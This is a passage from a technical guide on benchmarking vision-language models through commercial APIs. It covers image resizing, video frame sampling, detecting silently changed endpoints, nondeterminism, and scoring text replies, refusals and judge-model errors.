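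Vohra and Xu wrote a check to predict which photos need tiles. It estimates, from the size of the photo and the model's readable size, whether a detail 16 pixels tall will survive, and zooms in only if it will not. They expected the check to score within 2 points of tiling every photo while using at most 60% of the tokens, but this held for none of the six models. For Claude and Gemini, the check sent at least 96% of the photos as they were and scored 11 to 14 points below tiling. Vohra and Xu also expected the flagged photos to score lower than the rest when sent as they were, and this prediction failed too. The check flagged at most 21 photos for Claude and Gemini, and Flash did better on those than on the rest.

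This is probably because recognising an object takes much more detail than reading half of a set of printed codes. The typical target in V*Bench is 36 pixels across its shorter side, well above the readable size, yet tiles still raised Claude's and Gemini's scores by 8 to 18 points. A reading test can therefore show that a service erases a detail, but a detail large enough to be read in the test may still be too small for the actual question.

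Vohra and Xu also collected only one answer per question and setting, so their error margins do not include variation between runs. All models ran at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might change the results. Google paid for the Gemini calls with research credits but had no say over the study. The companies can change their rules at any time, so the team should treat these numbers as measurements from late 2026 and run its own check.

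### A check before the main test

The check takes about a day and needs few calls compared with the main test.

1. Read the documentation for the exact model and setting, save a dated copy, and write down the limits. A short script can then count how many of the 1,000 images exceed them. The team should include limits on file size. Anthropic allows 10 MB per image after encoding for upload, which makes a file about a third larger, so the original can be at most about 7.5 MB.

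2. Compare the predicted token counts with those that the service reports. The team sends a prompt with and without a test image and subtracts. For an image of 4000 by 3000 pixels, the rules predict 4,740 tokens for a newer Claude model, 1,064 for Gemini at its default, and 14,100 for OpenAI's default or 2,942 for "high". If a newer Claude model came back with 1,564, the team would know that the service had applied the older limits. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* makes the prediction for OpenAI's models and warns when an image is too large. Vohra and Xu's predictions matched the reported counts for every accepted image in their reading test.

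3. Run a small reading test, because a matching token count does not prove that the detail survived. Gemini reports the same 1,064 tokens for a small photo and a huge one. The team could use 20 codes at each of six text sizes, on its most common image size and its largest, for 240 calls per model. It can also shrink some of the images itself to the size that the rules predict and send them again. If the model reads these better than the originals, the service is probably removing more than its documentation describes. Small differences mean little, since a model that reads half of all codes will often get anywhere from 6 to 14 out of 20.

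4. Decide whether to use default settings or equalised inputs, and state the choice next to every score.

Anthropic lets a user mark an image so that the API returns an error instead of shrinking it. Marking images this way in the main test alerts evaluators if a new batch of images or a change of model causes resizing again.

### Default settings or equalised inputs

The team can send each original file with the service's default settings. The score then describes what an ordinary customer gets, including any shrinking or rejection of images. This is the right choice for a buyer who will use the service in the same way. The team should report the share of images rejected, the accuracy on all images and the accuracy on accepted images, so that readers can tell rejections from wrong answers.

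To equalise inputs, the team resizes every large image itself to a size that all the services leave alone, and sends the same file to every model. The score then measures how well each model uses the same pixels. For 4:3 photos, 1792 by 1344 pixels is convenient. Both dimensions are multiples of 28 and 32, so the image divides into whole patches for Claude, OpenAI and Qwen. It takes 3,072 tokens on Claude and 2,352 patches on OpenAI, which is under OpenAI's limit even at "high". It is also narrower than the maximum width that Gemini seems to keep at its default setting. Older Claude models would still shrink it.

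Equalising image resolution removes an advantage that some services have. A customer can send a 12-megapixel photo at full resolution to OpenAI's default setting, but a test at 1792 by 1344 pixels doesn't measure that benefit. The number of tokens still differs between services, which affects the price of each call. Gemini represents the same 1792 by 1344 file with 1,064 tokens and Claude with 3,072.

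Teams that want to measure each model's best performance can send tiles to every model, as Vohra and Xu did. They should report this as a separate condition, because tiles help even when the service has removed nothing.

The team with $3,000 should use equalised inputs for its main test. Half of its question is about robustness, and a service that shrinks a photo after the team has blurred it may remove much of the blur. If the settings stay the same, images already within every limit reach the models unchanged in both conditions, so the team can also get a score for default settings by resending only the oversized images at their original size.

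To test rotated images, the team should rotate the actual pixels. Cameras often store a photo sideways with a note about which way is up, and Anthropic's software corrects the orientation, so a rotation that exists only in that note could disappear before the model receives the image.

### Video frames and audio

Services that accept video usually pass the model a selection of still frames. Google's *Video understanding* gives a default of one frame per second for all Gemini models and warns that this can miss details in fast action. For an event shorter than the gap between frames, the chance that at least one frame shows it is:

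chance = length of the event ÷ time between frames

If a service samples video at one frame per second, a referee's hand signal that lasts 0.4 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in a frame. In the other 60% of clips, the model never receives the signal, so a wrong answer about it doesn't measure the model's ability. At five frames per second, which a Gemini user can request, frames are 0.2 seconds apart and the signal always appears.

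Longer videos leave wider gaps between sampled frames. Nemotron's software takes two frames per second, up to 128 frames, so for an hour of video it takes one every 28 seconds. A five-second scene then has an 18% chance of appearing. The model can also skip parts of the picture that barely change between frames. Deshmukh and colleagues found that skipping half of the image tokens did not lower accuracy on LongVideoBench, a test of long-video understanding, but skipping 90% lowered it from 63.6 to 60.7.

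Video frames also get less detail than still images. Gemini uses 70 tokens for a video frame by default, compared with up to 1,120 for the same frame sent as an image. Small text that the model can read in a screenshot may be illegible in the video. Some Gemini models have an optional agentic mode that lets the model choose which parts of the video to load. A team that turns this mode on is also testing how well the model searches, and should say so.

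To compare models from different companies, the team usually has to extract the video frames itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only text and images as inputs, and OpenAI lists its separate audio model as accepting neither images nor video. Claude takes only the first frame of an animated image. The team can send every model the same numbered frames, but this removes the soundtrack that Gemini would otherwise receive. For requests with more than 20 images, Anthropic also sets a stricter size limit and advises keeping each side to 3,000 pixels or less. A one-minute clip at one frame per second already contains 60 images.

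Audio goes through similar preparation. Google reduces audio files to 16 kilobits per second, about a ninetieth of the rate of a CD, and merges all channels into one. A Gemini model therefore cannot tell from a stereo recording whether a car passed on the left or the right, and wrong answers to such questions should not count against it in a benchmark.

Google's documentation is inconsistent on some details. Its media resolution page gives 25 tokens per second of audio, while its audio guide gives 32. The video guide gives only 1 kilobit per second for a soundtrack. The team can check the token rate against the reported token count. To test sound quality, it can adapt the reading test by recording spoken codes at several volumes over background noise, sending them both as audio files and as video soundtracks, and comparing how many the model transcribes exactly.

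## Checking which model answers and keeping a record

A team may know how a service prepares images but not which model answers. If the team tests model A on clean images one week and on blurred images the next, and the owner replaces the model in between, the two scores come from different models with the same name.

### What can change behind a name

Many model names are aliases that a company redirects to a newer version when it releases one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through APIs. All nine provide dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish which version each alias currently points to. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

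A versioned name is safer. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights or configuration behind a model ID. The format is easy to misread, because claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version while the older claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias. Anthropic also warns that the software around a fixed model can change, including the router that distributes requests, the safety filters and the code that picks each token. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 3 November 2026 list a text watermark on two existing models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that lets software recognise the text later.

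Companies can also send requests made under one name to different models or servers, and none of the nine says in its replies which one handled the request. Abraham and Bucknall also found no company that lets an outsider verify the version name in a reply.

Providers retire old model versions. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API. Another host may keep a retired model for longer. Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic withdrew it. A host can also redirect an old name to a different model. In January 2026, Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a newer 14-billion-parameter model and recorded the change in its public changelog.

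Hosts of open-weight models may serve compressed copies. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI states the number format of each model. Replicate, another host, identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so a tester who saves the code can later request exactly the same copy.

### Why identical calls give different replies

At each step a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token. The temperature setting controls how logits become probabilities:

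probability of token i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Here z is a token's logit and T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model often picks a token other than the most likely one. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, so identical calls should return identical replies.

In practice, identical requests at temperature zero often get different replies. *GYROval* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one request to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different replies. The differences start with rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of the company's work, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A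 server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that changing server load, and therefore batch size, is the main cause. When two tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny rounding difference determines which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice.

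Such differences can grow larger when a model reasons before answering. Some of these models also don't accept a temperature of zero, according to *M-GATE* (2026), and Anthropic's API can reject any temperature setting for Claude Haiku 5.5. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports that five identical runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 video clips averaged 73.0% accuracy, with the best run 7.0 points above the worst, a difference of three clips. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 16% and 37% of the clips received different labels in repeated runs, depending on the set-up. Average accuracy would vary less on a test of 1,000 questions, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out, but individual answers could be just as unstable.

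Setting the temperature to zero also changes the measurement. If a model gives the right letter a probability of 60%, it answers correctly in about 60% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in nearly all runs at zero. The team should therefore choose the temperature based on what it wants to measure, rather than set it to zero expecting repeatable results.

For model C, the team can remove this variation altogether. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that returns the same reply whatever the batch size but runs about 34% slower on average. The owners of A and B would have to install such software themselves.

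### Tests for a changed model

One different answer is poor evidence of a new model, because replies from the same model also vary. Asking the model what it is also helps little. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models usually gave only their family name and developer. Direct questions about size or compression got correct answers less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction could make a model give another model's name.

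**Model equality testing** compares two collections of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proceed as follows:

1. Collect about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from the API, and as many from a reference. The reference can be the published weights on the tester's own machine, or the same API at an earlier date.
2. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
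3. Compute distance = average agreement within the reference + average agreement within the API − 2 × average agreement between the two.
4. Shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recompute the distance. If very few shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the models differ.

Suppose two replies from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, and a reply from the reference and one from the API agree at 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the sources were the same, the distance would be close to zero. In simulations, the test detected altered models with a median power of 77.4%. An audit of a live endpoint cost less than a dollar.

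The test works on closed models if the team has saved earlier replies, but it can react to trivial differences. One host left out the space at the start of each reply, and the test flagged that host every time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that restoring the space reduced the detection rate to 21%.

**The rank-based uniformity test**, which Zhu and colleagues propose, requires the open weights but only one API reply per prompt. The tester generates 100 replies to the same prompt on a local machine, then scores all the replies, including the API's, by how far down the local model's ranking of likely tokens their tokens fall. If the API runs the same model, its reply's score is equally likely to take any position among the local scores. Over 100 prompts, about ten API replies should therefore land in each tenth of the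 positions. A standard statistical test measures the departure from this even spread.

Zhu and colleagues replaced a growing share of the API's replies with replies from a compressed copy of the model, and averaged the detection rate over all shares. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 for four-bit copies of three models, but only 0.05 to 0.13 for eight-bit copies.

Both tests are harder to use because honest hosts choose different temperatures, add default instructions or discourage repeated words, often without documenting it. When TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, set the alarm thresholds high enough to tolerate such choices, neither test could detect a host that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. TokenRhythm's own method, **API-TAIL**, distinguishes a changed setting, which shifts all replies, from a substitute model, which adds a few odd ones. It also needs the weights,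 which it uses to score how unlikely each reply is under the genuine model. It then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the replies that are still far too unlikely. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarms on at most 6.9% of audits of any honest endpoint.

**Log-probability tracking** needs a service that returns log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat the request to average out rounding noise, do the same later, and compare each token's average log-probability. Shuffling the two groups, as in model equality testing, shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning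 (further training) on one example. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log-probabilities.

**B3IT** gets nearly the same sensitivity from text alone. It monitors border inputs, for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely, because an input with a clear winner would not reveal a small update. Suppose two tokens have equal logits and the temperature is 0.01. Each has a probability of 50%. If an update raises one logit by 0.05, that token's probability becomes 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%.

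In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) find border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They save 50 replies to each of five such inputs. Each later check collects three replies per input, or 15 calls in total, and compares the mix of answers with the saved replies. Three replies to a single input are too few to judge by, because an unchanged model whose answers split 50:50 would give three identical replies in a quarter of checks. With five such inputs, this would happen on all of them in only one check in 1,024.

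These researchers score each method by the chance that it ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. In tests on altered copies of nine small open-weight models, B3IT scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next best black-box method, a temperature-zero version of model equality testing, scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. When the only change to a model was a single fine-tuning step, B3IT still scored 0.87.

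B3IT needs access to the first token the model generates, so it failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning. It would also be hard to use with Claude Haiku 5.5, which by default reasons without showing the text and can reject a temperature setting.

| Method | What the tester needs | API calls per check | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | replies from a reference or an earlier date | 200 to 250 | under $1 per audit |
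| Rank-based uniformity test | the open weights on a local machine | 100 | API calls plus 10,000 local replies |
| API-TAIL | the open weights on a local machine | 200 | under $0.16 plus 2 to 8 GPU-minutes |
| Log-probability tracking | log-probabilities from the API | about 10, one token each | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| B3IT | a low temperature and a visible first token | 15, one token each | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |

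### How often endpoints differ or change

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 reseller endpoints on obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, and 7 gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised. Most of the suspect endpoints claimed to offer expensive Claude models. A team testing a closed model should therefore buy access from its owner or an authorised cloud service.

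Log-probability tracking on 189 endpoints over more than four months flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. None of the hosts the researchers contacted confirmed a change. B3IT found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, including Together AI's switch from the old Mistral model. At these rates, an endpoint has roughly a 3% to 9% chance of changing during a two-week evaluation.

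Hosts of the same model also differ in stability. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to a fixed set of prompts every few hours, using 800 short requests each time. In November 2025, the host DeepInfra's copy of Kimi K2 differed at nearly every check, while the copy served by Moonshot, the model's developer, never did. When the same monitoring flagged the host Parasail a month later, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a failure.

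An alarm can occur without a change in accuracy. One fine-tuning step will rarely alter a benchmark score, and a new hardware provider may not either. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between their distance measure and differences in accuracy on a coding test. The team can use these methods to decide when to check its results, but it has to repeat some of its own questions to find out whether the results are affected.

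### The gap for images

The researchers validated all of these methods on text prompts and ran the controlled sensitivity tests on open-weight models. Zhu and colleagues included a vision model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, but sent it no images. TokenRhythm used only text to audit hosts of Qwen3.8-27B, a model that Vohra and Xu had tested on photos. Gao and colleagues left other kinds of data to future work.

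A text check can detect new language weights but would miss a new rule for shrinking images, because a prompt such as "x" never passes through the image-resizing step. Model equality testing is the easiest method to adapt because it compares only the replies, so the prompts can contain images. The reading test can also supply a visual version of border inputs, using codes printed at the size where the model reads about half of them correctly. A small loss of image detail should noticeably lower that share. Nobody has yet measured how reliably either adaptation works, so a result showing no change would be weaker evidence than the published figures for text suggest.

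### A routine for the evaluation

1. **Pin the version.** The team uses a full model ID instead of an alias and checks that the retirement date is well after the planned end of the study. Anthropic's *Get a Model* documents an API call that returns the ID behind an alias. On a gateway such as OpenRouter, the team should also fix the host, or different hosts may answer different questions.

2. **Build a small check set.** It could contain 20 images with a request for a one-sentence description and five codes near the smallest readable size. Ten replies to each make 250 calls. At 3,072 tokens per image and Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, one round costs about $6 before output.

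3. **Run the set before, halfway through and after the evaluation.** Comparing the two later rounds with the first, for both A and B, makes four tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 19%. A 1% threshold reduces it to about 4%. The team should repeat a failed check before acting on it. If a service permits log-probability tracking or B3IT, hourly checks cost almost nothing and date a change much more precisely.

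4. **Interleave the models and conditions.** The team sends the clean and corrupted versions of each question to A, B and C close together in time, and puts the questions in random order. Suppose that blur always costs model A 5 points, and that an update halfway through lowers its clean accuracy from 85% to 80%. If the team runs all clean images first, it will measure 85% and then 75%, and report a drop of 10 points. With interleaving it will measure 82.5% and 77.5%, and the drop of 5 points is correct.

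5. **Rerun what a change affects.** If a temporary fault caused the alarm and the service has recovered, the team repeats the calls made during the fault. If the owner has permanently replaced the model, the *earlier* calls are the ones to repeat, because only the new version is still available. When that would cost too much, the team can report the periods before and after the change separately. The results for the other two models remain valid.

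The check questions should look like ordinary use. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Mixing the check questions into the main run makes them harder to recognise.

Model C needs less attention. The team records the GPU type, the versions of the serving software, and a hash of the weight files, a short code that changes if any byte in them changes.

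### What to save

Once a company retires a model, nobody can repeat the calls, but others can still check the scoring and look for errors if the team has kept a full record. For each call, it should save:

- The exact bytes of every image, audio or video file sent, after any resizing or corruption. A description such as "blur, severity 3" is not enough, because two software libraries can produce different pixels from it.
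- The full prompt, including any system instructions and the order of the answer options.
- All settings, with a note of those left at their defaults, such as temperature, image detail, reasoning and the limit on output length.
- The date and time in UTC, the host, the model name requested and the version that the service reported.
- The raw reply before any software extracts an answer from it, including refusals, the stated reason for stopping and any reasoning text that the service returns.
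- Every error and retry, including rejected images.
- The token counts for input, output and reasoning. A sudden change in the input count for the same image is the cheapest sign of a new resizing rule.

The team should add to its record the results of its check rounds, its code and the dated copies it has already made of the service's documentation and terms. The terms matter because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, explicitly or through broad clauses about competing products. A complete record also lets later teams reuse the item-level results instead of paying for the same calls.

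When images are private or under copyright, the team can publish a hash of each file and share the files with reviewers who agree to keep them confidential. Reviewers can then check the files against the hashes, and the questions stay out of future training data.

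## Getting and scoring answers when only text comes back

The team must now mark each raw reply right or wrong. For model C, it can use the probabilities instead. For A and B, it usually has only text, and two reasonable ways of interpreting the same text can give scores several points apart.

### Scoring by log-probability

To score a multiple-choice question from log-probabilities, the evaluator ends the prompt just before the answer letter and looks up the log-probability of each letter as the next token. The letter with the highest value counts as the model's answer. If A, B, C and D get −2.3, −0.4, −1.9 and −3.0, the answer is B, with a probability of e^−0.4, or 67%. When the options are phrases, the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of each option's tokens and usually divides by the number of tokens, because long options otherwise tend to score lower than short ones.

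This method always yields an answer and shows how sure the model was, but many closed models don't support it. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, users report, quoting an API error, that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that both models return them when reasoning is off, but not when the request also forces a fixed reply format. On Google's forum, a reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* confirmed that Gemini did not offer them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. Turning reasoning off to get log-probabilities means testing a different configuration from the one most people would use for hard questions. Claude Opus 5.5 does not allow reasoning to be turned off, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

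### Multiple choice

The closest substitute is to ask the model for a letter and extract it with a parser, a short program that searches the reply for the answer. Parsers make mistakes. For example, one that takes the first standalone capital letter will extract A from "A closer look at the diagram suggests C". The team can ask every model to end its reply with a line such as "Answer: C", parse only that line, and set aside replies without it. It should also check the parser by hand on about 100 replies from each model, because models phrase their answers differently.

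Multiple choice rewards guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among N options:

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ N

On four-option questions, a model that can answer 60% and guesses the rest at random scores 70%. If blur reduces the share it can answer to 40%, the score falls to 55%, so a 20-point loss looks like a 15-point loss.

Some models also prefer certain positions, such as the first option. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, which introduced the benchmark collection DatBench in January 2026, addresses both problems with circular evaluation. The evaluator asks each question several times, rotating the options, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. A model that guesses independently on four rotations of a four-option question gets credit once in 256 attempts on average. In tests of 27 open-weight models, the weakest scored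 20% to 30% under ordinary scoring and near zero under circular evaluation.

Circular evaluation of four-option questions needs four times as many calls. A cheaper method is to shuffle the options once per question and keep that order for every model and every version of the image. This evens out position preferences but does not correct for guessing. Neither method works when the options are part of the image, as in *mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025), where models see screenshots of whole questions from India's JEE Advanced university entrance exam.

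### Short free answers

Without answer options, a model has to produce the answer itself. The DatologyAI Team removed the options from AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. The average accuracy of 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. The model that had done best with options lost nearly 35 points.

Guessing explains less than half of this fall. A model that could answer 40.53% of the questions unaided and guessed among four options on the rest would score about 55%. The options may account for some of the other 22 points, because they let a model rule out wrong answers or recognise a right one it would not have produced, and they show what kind of answer is expected. The judge model that marked the free answers may also have rejected some good ones. Still, most users of these models ask questions without supplying options, so the lower figure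 is probably closer to what they experience.

Some multiple-choice questions do not work as open-ended ones. In LogicVista, a set of visual puzzles, the options are themselves pictures. Many questions in MMBench and MME-RealWorld are too vague without their options, and some ask for a count of objects in a crowded scene where only the rough number matters. The DatologyAI Team kept all three sets as multiple choice.

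A program can mark free-text answers that are numbers, codes or single words if the team decides in advance what counts as a match. The program should accept "2.40" for 2.4 and allow a set tolerance for values read from a chart. When Mukherjee and Ghosh compared answer keys for the Indian exam, most of the disagreements were on numerical questions, where the official key gives a range of accepted values and other published solutions give a single value.

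### Judge models and how to correct them

For longer answers, the team needs either human graders or a judge model, which receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer. The DatologyAI Team used the open-weight Qwen3-30B as its judge. Mukherjee and Ghosh used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the reasoning in 400 replies, partly because it was not among the models they were testing, and then reviewed its ratings themselves. Such quality ratings are a poor substitute for marking answers right or wrong, because Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 received average ratings of 7.07 and 7.08 out of 10, although their accuracy on the exam was 40.4% and 83.9%.

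A judge that is slightly too lenient raises every score, and grading more replies does not help. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, describe methods that correct such a judge with a small number of human grades. The simplest version counts each right answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0:

corrected accuracy = judge's average over all replies + average of (human mark − judge mark) in the human-graded sample

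Suppose the judge accepts 720 of model A's 1,000 replies, or 72%. The team draws 200 replies at random and grades them by hand. Among these, the judge accepted 16 that the human rejected and rejected 4 that the human accepted. The average difference between the human and judge grades is (4 − 16) ÷ 200, or −6 points, so the corrected accuracy is 66%. The 95% margin for these 1,000 replies is about 4 points either way. With the 200 human grades alone it would be about 6 points, so the judge adds information despite its errors.

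The sample has to be random. If the team had graded only 100 replies for which the judge's verdicts seemed uncertain, and found 30 that it had wrongly accepted, the formula would subtract 30 points from the overall score. The team can deliberately grade more of these replies only if it weights every graded reply by the inverse of its chance of selection.

The correction for one model may be wrong for another, because a judge can be more lenient towards long, confident replies. The correction may also differ between clean and blurred images. For three models and two conditions, the team would need six samples, or 1,200 human grades. At 20 seconds each, the grading takes just under seven hours. The graders should not know which model wrote a reply.

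The answer key can be wrong too. The DatologyAI Team took the items that all 27 models had failed and asked GPT-5.2 whether each was flawed. It rejected 24.3% of MMMU-Pro and 42.07% of the items on spatial reasoning, often because the image was too unclear to answer from. These shares may be too high, since GPT-5.2 had instructions to reject an item when in doubt. A team with 1,000 questions can look at the ones that A, B and C all miss.

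### Confidence without probabilities

The team can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage after each answer, then compare those percentages with how often the answers are right. Suppose the model gives 90% confidence in 300 replies, of which 75% are right, and 60% confidence in 100 replies, of which 55% are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points. The average gap weighted by the number of replies, called the expected calibration error, is 12.5 points. A stated percentage is generated text, so the team should not treat it as the model's underlying probability, which the service does not return. Asking for confidence can also change the answers, so the team should include the request either in every prompt or in a separate run.

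Another way to measure confidence is to repeat the question. Mukherjee and Ghosh asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if it appeared in a large enough share of the replies (at least 35% for GPT-5). The exam deducts marks for wrong answers, so skipping doubtful questions can raise the score. With this filter, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 254 to 285 marks out of 360 and the much weaker InternVL3-8B from −22 to 13, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 300. These results show that unstable answers are often wrong, at least for some models. However, the method takes ten calls per question, and a model can repeat the same mistake all ten times.

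### The no-image control

Some questions can be answered without the image. DatBench's examples include "What color is the toilet?", which a model can answer with "white", and a question about the number of stages in a mosquito's development. To find such questions, the DatologyAI Team gave all 27 models the questions without the images. Models answered over 70% of VQA-v2 this way, but that figure includes every question that at least one model got right, so it does not mean that any single model would score 70%. Counting questions this way would not work for multiple choice, because 27 models guessing at random would together answer 99.96% of four-option questions. The team therefore set the threshold at about six correct models for most multiple-choice sets, close to the number expected to guess correctly by chance.

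An evaluator with three models can use a simpler control and compute, for each of them:

contribution of the image = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

Calls without the image are cheap because they contain no image tokens. The prompt should ask for a best guess. Otherwise one model may reply that no image is attached while another guesses, and the first will appear to rely more on images.

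Across the DatBench models, having the images added 60.2 points on counting but only 13.0 on mathematics and 14.9 on spatial reasoning. A small gain can mean that the questions are easy to guess without the images, or that the models get little out of them. The second probably matters for spatial reasoning, where even the best model scored only 36.8% on DatBench's selected items with the images.

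The control is harder to run when the question is inside the image, because the text has to be transcribed first. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.5% on screenshots from the 2025 Indian exam. It scored 57.4% on text transcribed by the model Gemma 3 27B, and 31.1% on text from EasyOCR, a program that garbles formulas. Much of the drop to 31.1% comes from transcription errors. When Mukherjee and Ghosh instead removed only the diagrams from the screenshots, the model still scored 66.3%.

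### Questions seen in training

A model may also answer correctly because the question was in its training data, which evaluators call contamination. The no-image control detects some cases, such as when a model gives the exact number on a bus without being given the image. It does not detect cases where a familiar image prompts the model to reproduce the answer that went with it in training.

A better test for contamination is to compare models' scores on old and new questions. Mukherjee and Ghosh compared scores on the 2019 to 2024 exams with scores on the May 2025 exam, whose answers came out on 2 June. GPT-5 fell from 84.8% to 79.5%, OpenAI's o3 fell by 4.7 points and Llama 4 Maverick by 8.1, while several weak models improved slightly. They conclude that contamination is modest. However, the 2025 set has only 190 items, and it includes its questions in both English and Hindi. At 80%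 accuracy, the margin of error would be almost 6 points even if all 190 items were independent. The new exam may also have been harder, which is impossible to judge from models that score close to chance on both sets.

For a closed model, the team has to rely on the owner to say when the training data ends. The team can take 100 new photographs, write questions about them and compare the model's results on these with its results on older items. It can also change a few numbers in an existing chart so that a remembered answer becomes wrong.

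### Refusals, errors and cut-off replies

A reply without a usable answer differs from a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the labels its API uses to mark how each reply ended, including separate ones for a normal end, a reply that reached the output limit, a refusal and a conversation that filled the model's context window. The team's record already contains this label, so the team can use it to sort the replies before scoring them.

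Refusals are easy to miss. On Claude Opus 5.5, a refusal arrives with the same status code as a successful reply, so a program that only checks for errors will pass it to the parser, which finds no answer letter. Anthropic offers an option to retry a refused question on another of its models. The team should leave this off, or its score will combine answers from two models. A reply can also end normally but contain nothing, and Anthropic's *Umgang mit Stop-Gründen*, the German version of its guide, includes code to detect this.

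Reasoning models' replies are often cut off because the reasoning uses up part of the output limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply, the DatologyAI Team found that the reasoning versions of models were 53.5% less accurate, in relative terms, than the ordinary versions at reading text in scenes. The team attribute this to unproductive loops of reasoning. Wrong replies from the reasoning models averaged about 1,197 tokens, so most stayed well below the limit. Some may still have reached it, and a reader would need the number of cut-off replies to tell reading errors from lack of space.

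The table shows how much the treatment can matter. In this invented example, model A answers 780 of 1,000 questions correctly and 130 incorrectly, and its other 90 replies have no usable answer. The last column adds up the gains from top to bottom.

| Reply | Number | Treatment | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong answer | 910 | count all 90 others as wrong | 78.0% |
| Server error | 20 | send again, 17 right | 79.7% |
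| Empty | 10 | send again, 7 right | 80.4% |
| Cut off | 20 | send again with a higher limit, 12 right | 81.6% |
| Unreadable format | 10 | read by hand, 8 right | 82.4% |
| Refusal | 30 | count as wrong | 82.4% |

If the team had dropped all 90 replies instead, it would have reported 780 of 910, or 85.7%. That score would be too high, because a customer whose question the model refuses gets no answer. Server errors are weak evidence about the model, so resending those questions is fair. The team should report refusals separately and keep them in the total, along with any replies that are still cut off at the higher limit. Images that a service rejects form another group. A reply that the detail is too small to see should count as an ordinary answer.

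The rules have to be the same for clean and corrupted images. Blur may make a model reason for longer, so more replies reach the output limit. If 1% of clean replies and 5% of blurred ones reach it, the limit can account for up to 4 percentage points of the measured drop.

### A score of zero in BRUCE

In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested seven models on clean and damaged images in August 2026. One of their three test sets consists of English multiple-choice chemistry questions from mmJEE-Eval. They applied blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping to the centre, each at four severities. In a separate experiment, they removed increasingly large parts of the image from the top, bottom, left or right.

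| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.00% | 0.82% | 13.59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.52% | 6.39% | 1.22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.74% | 20.79% | 12.91% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13.04% | 17.80% | 14.40% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 21.74% | 23.19% | 7.86% |
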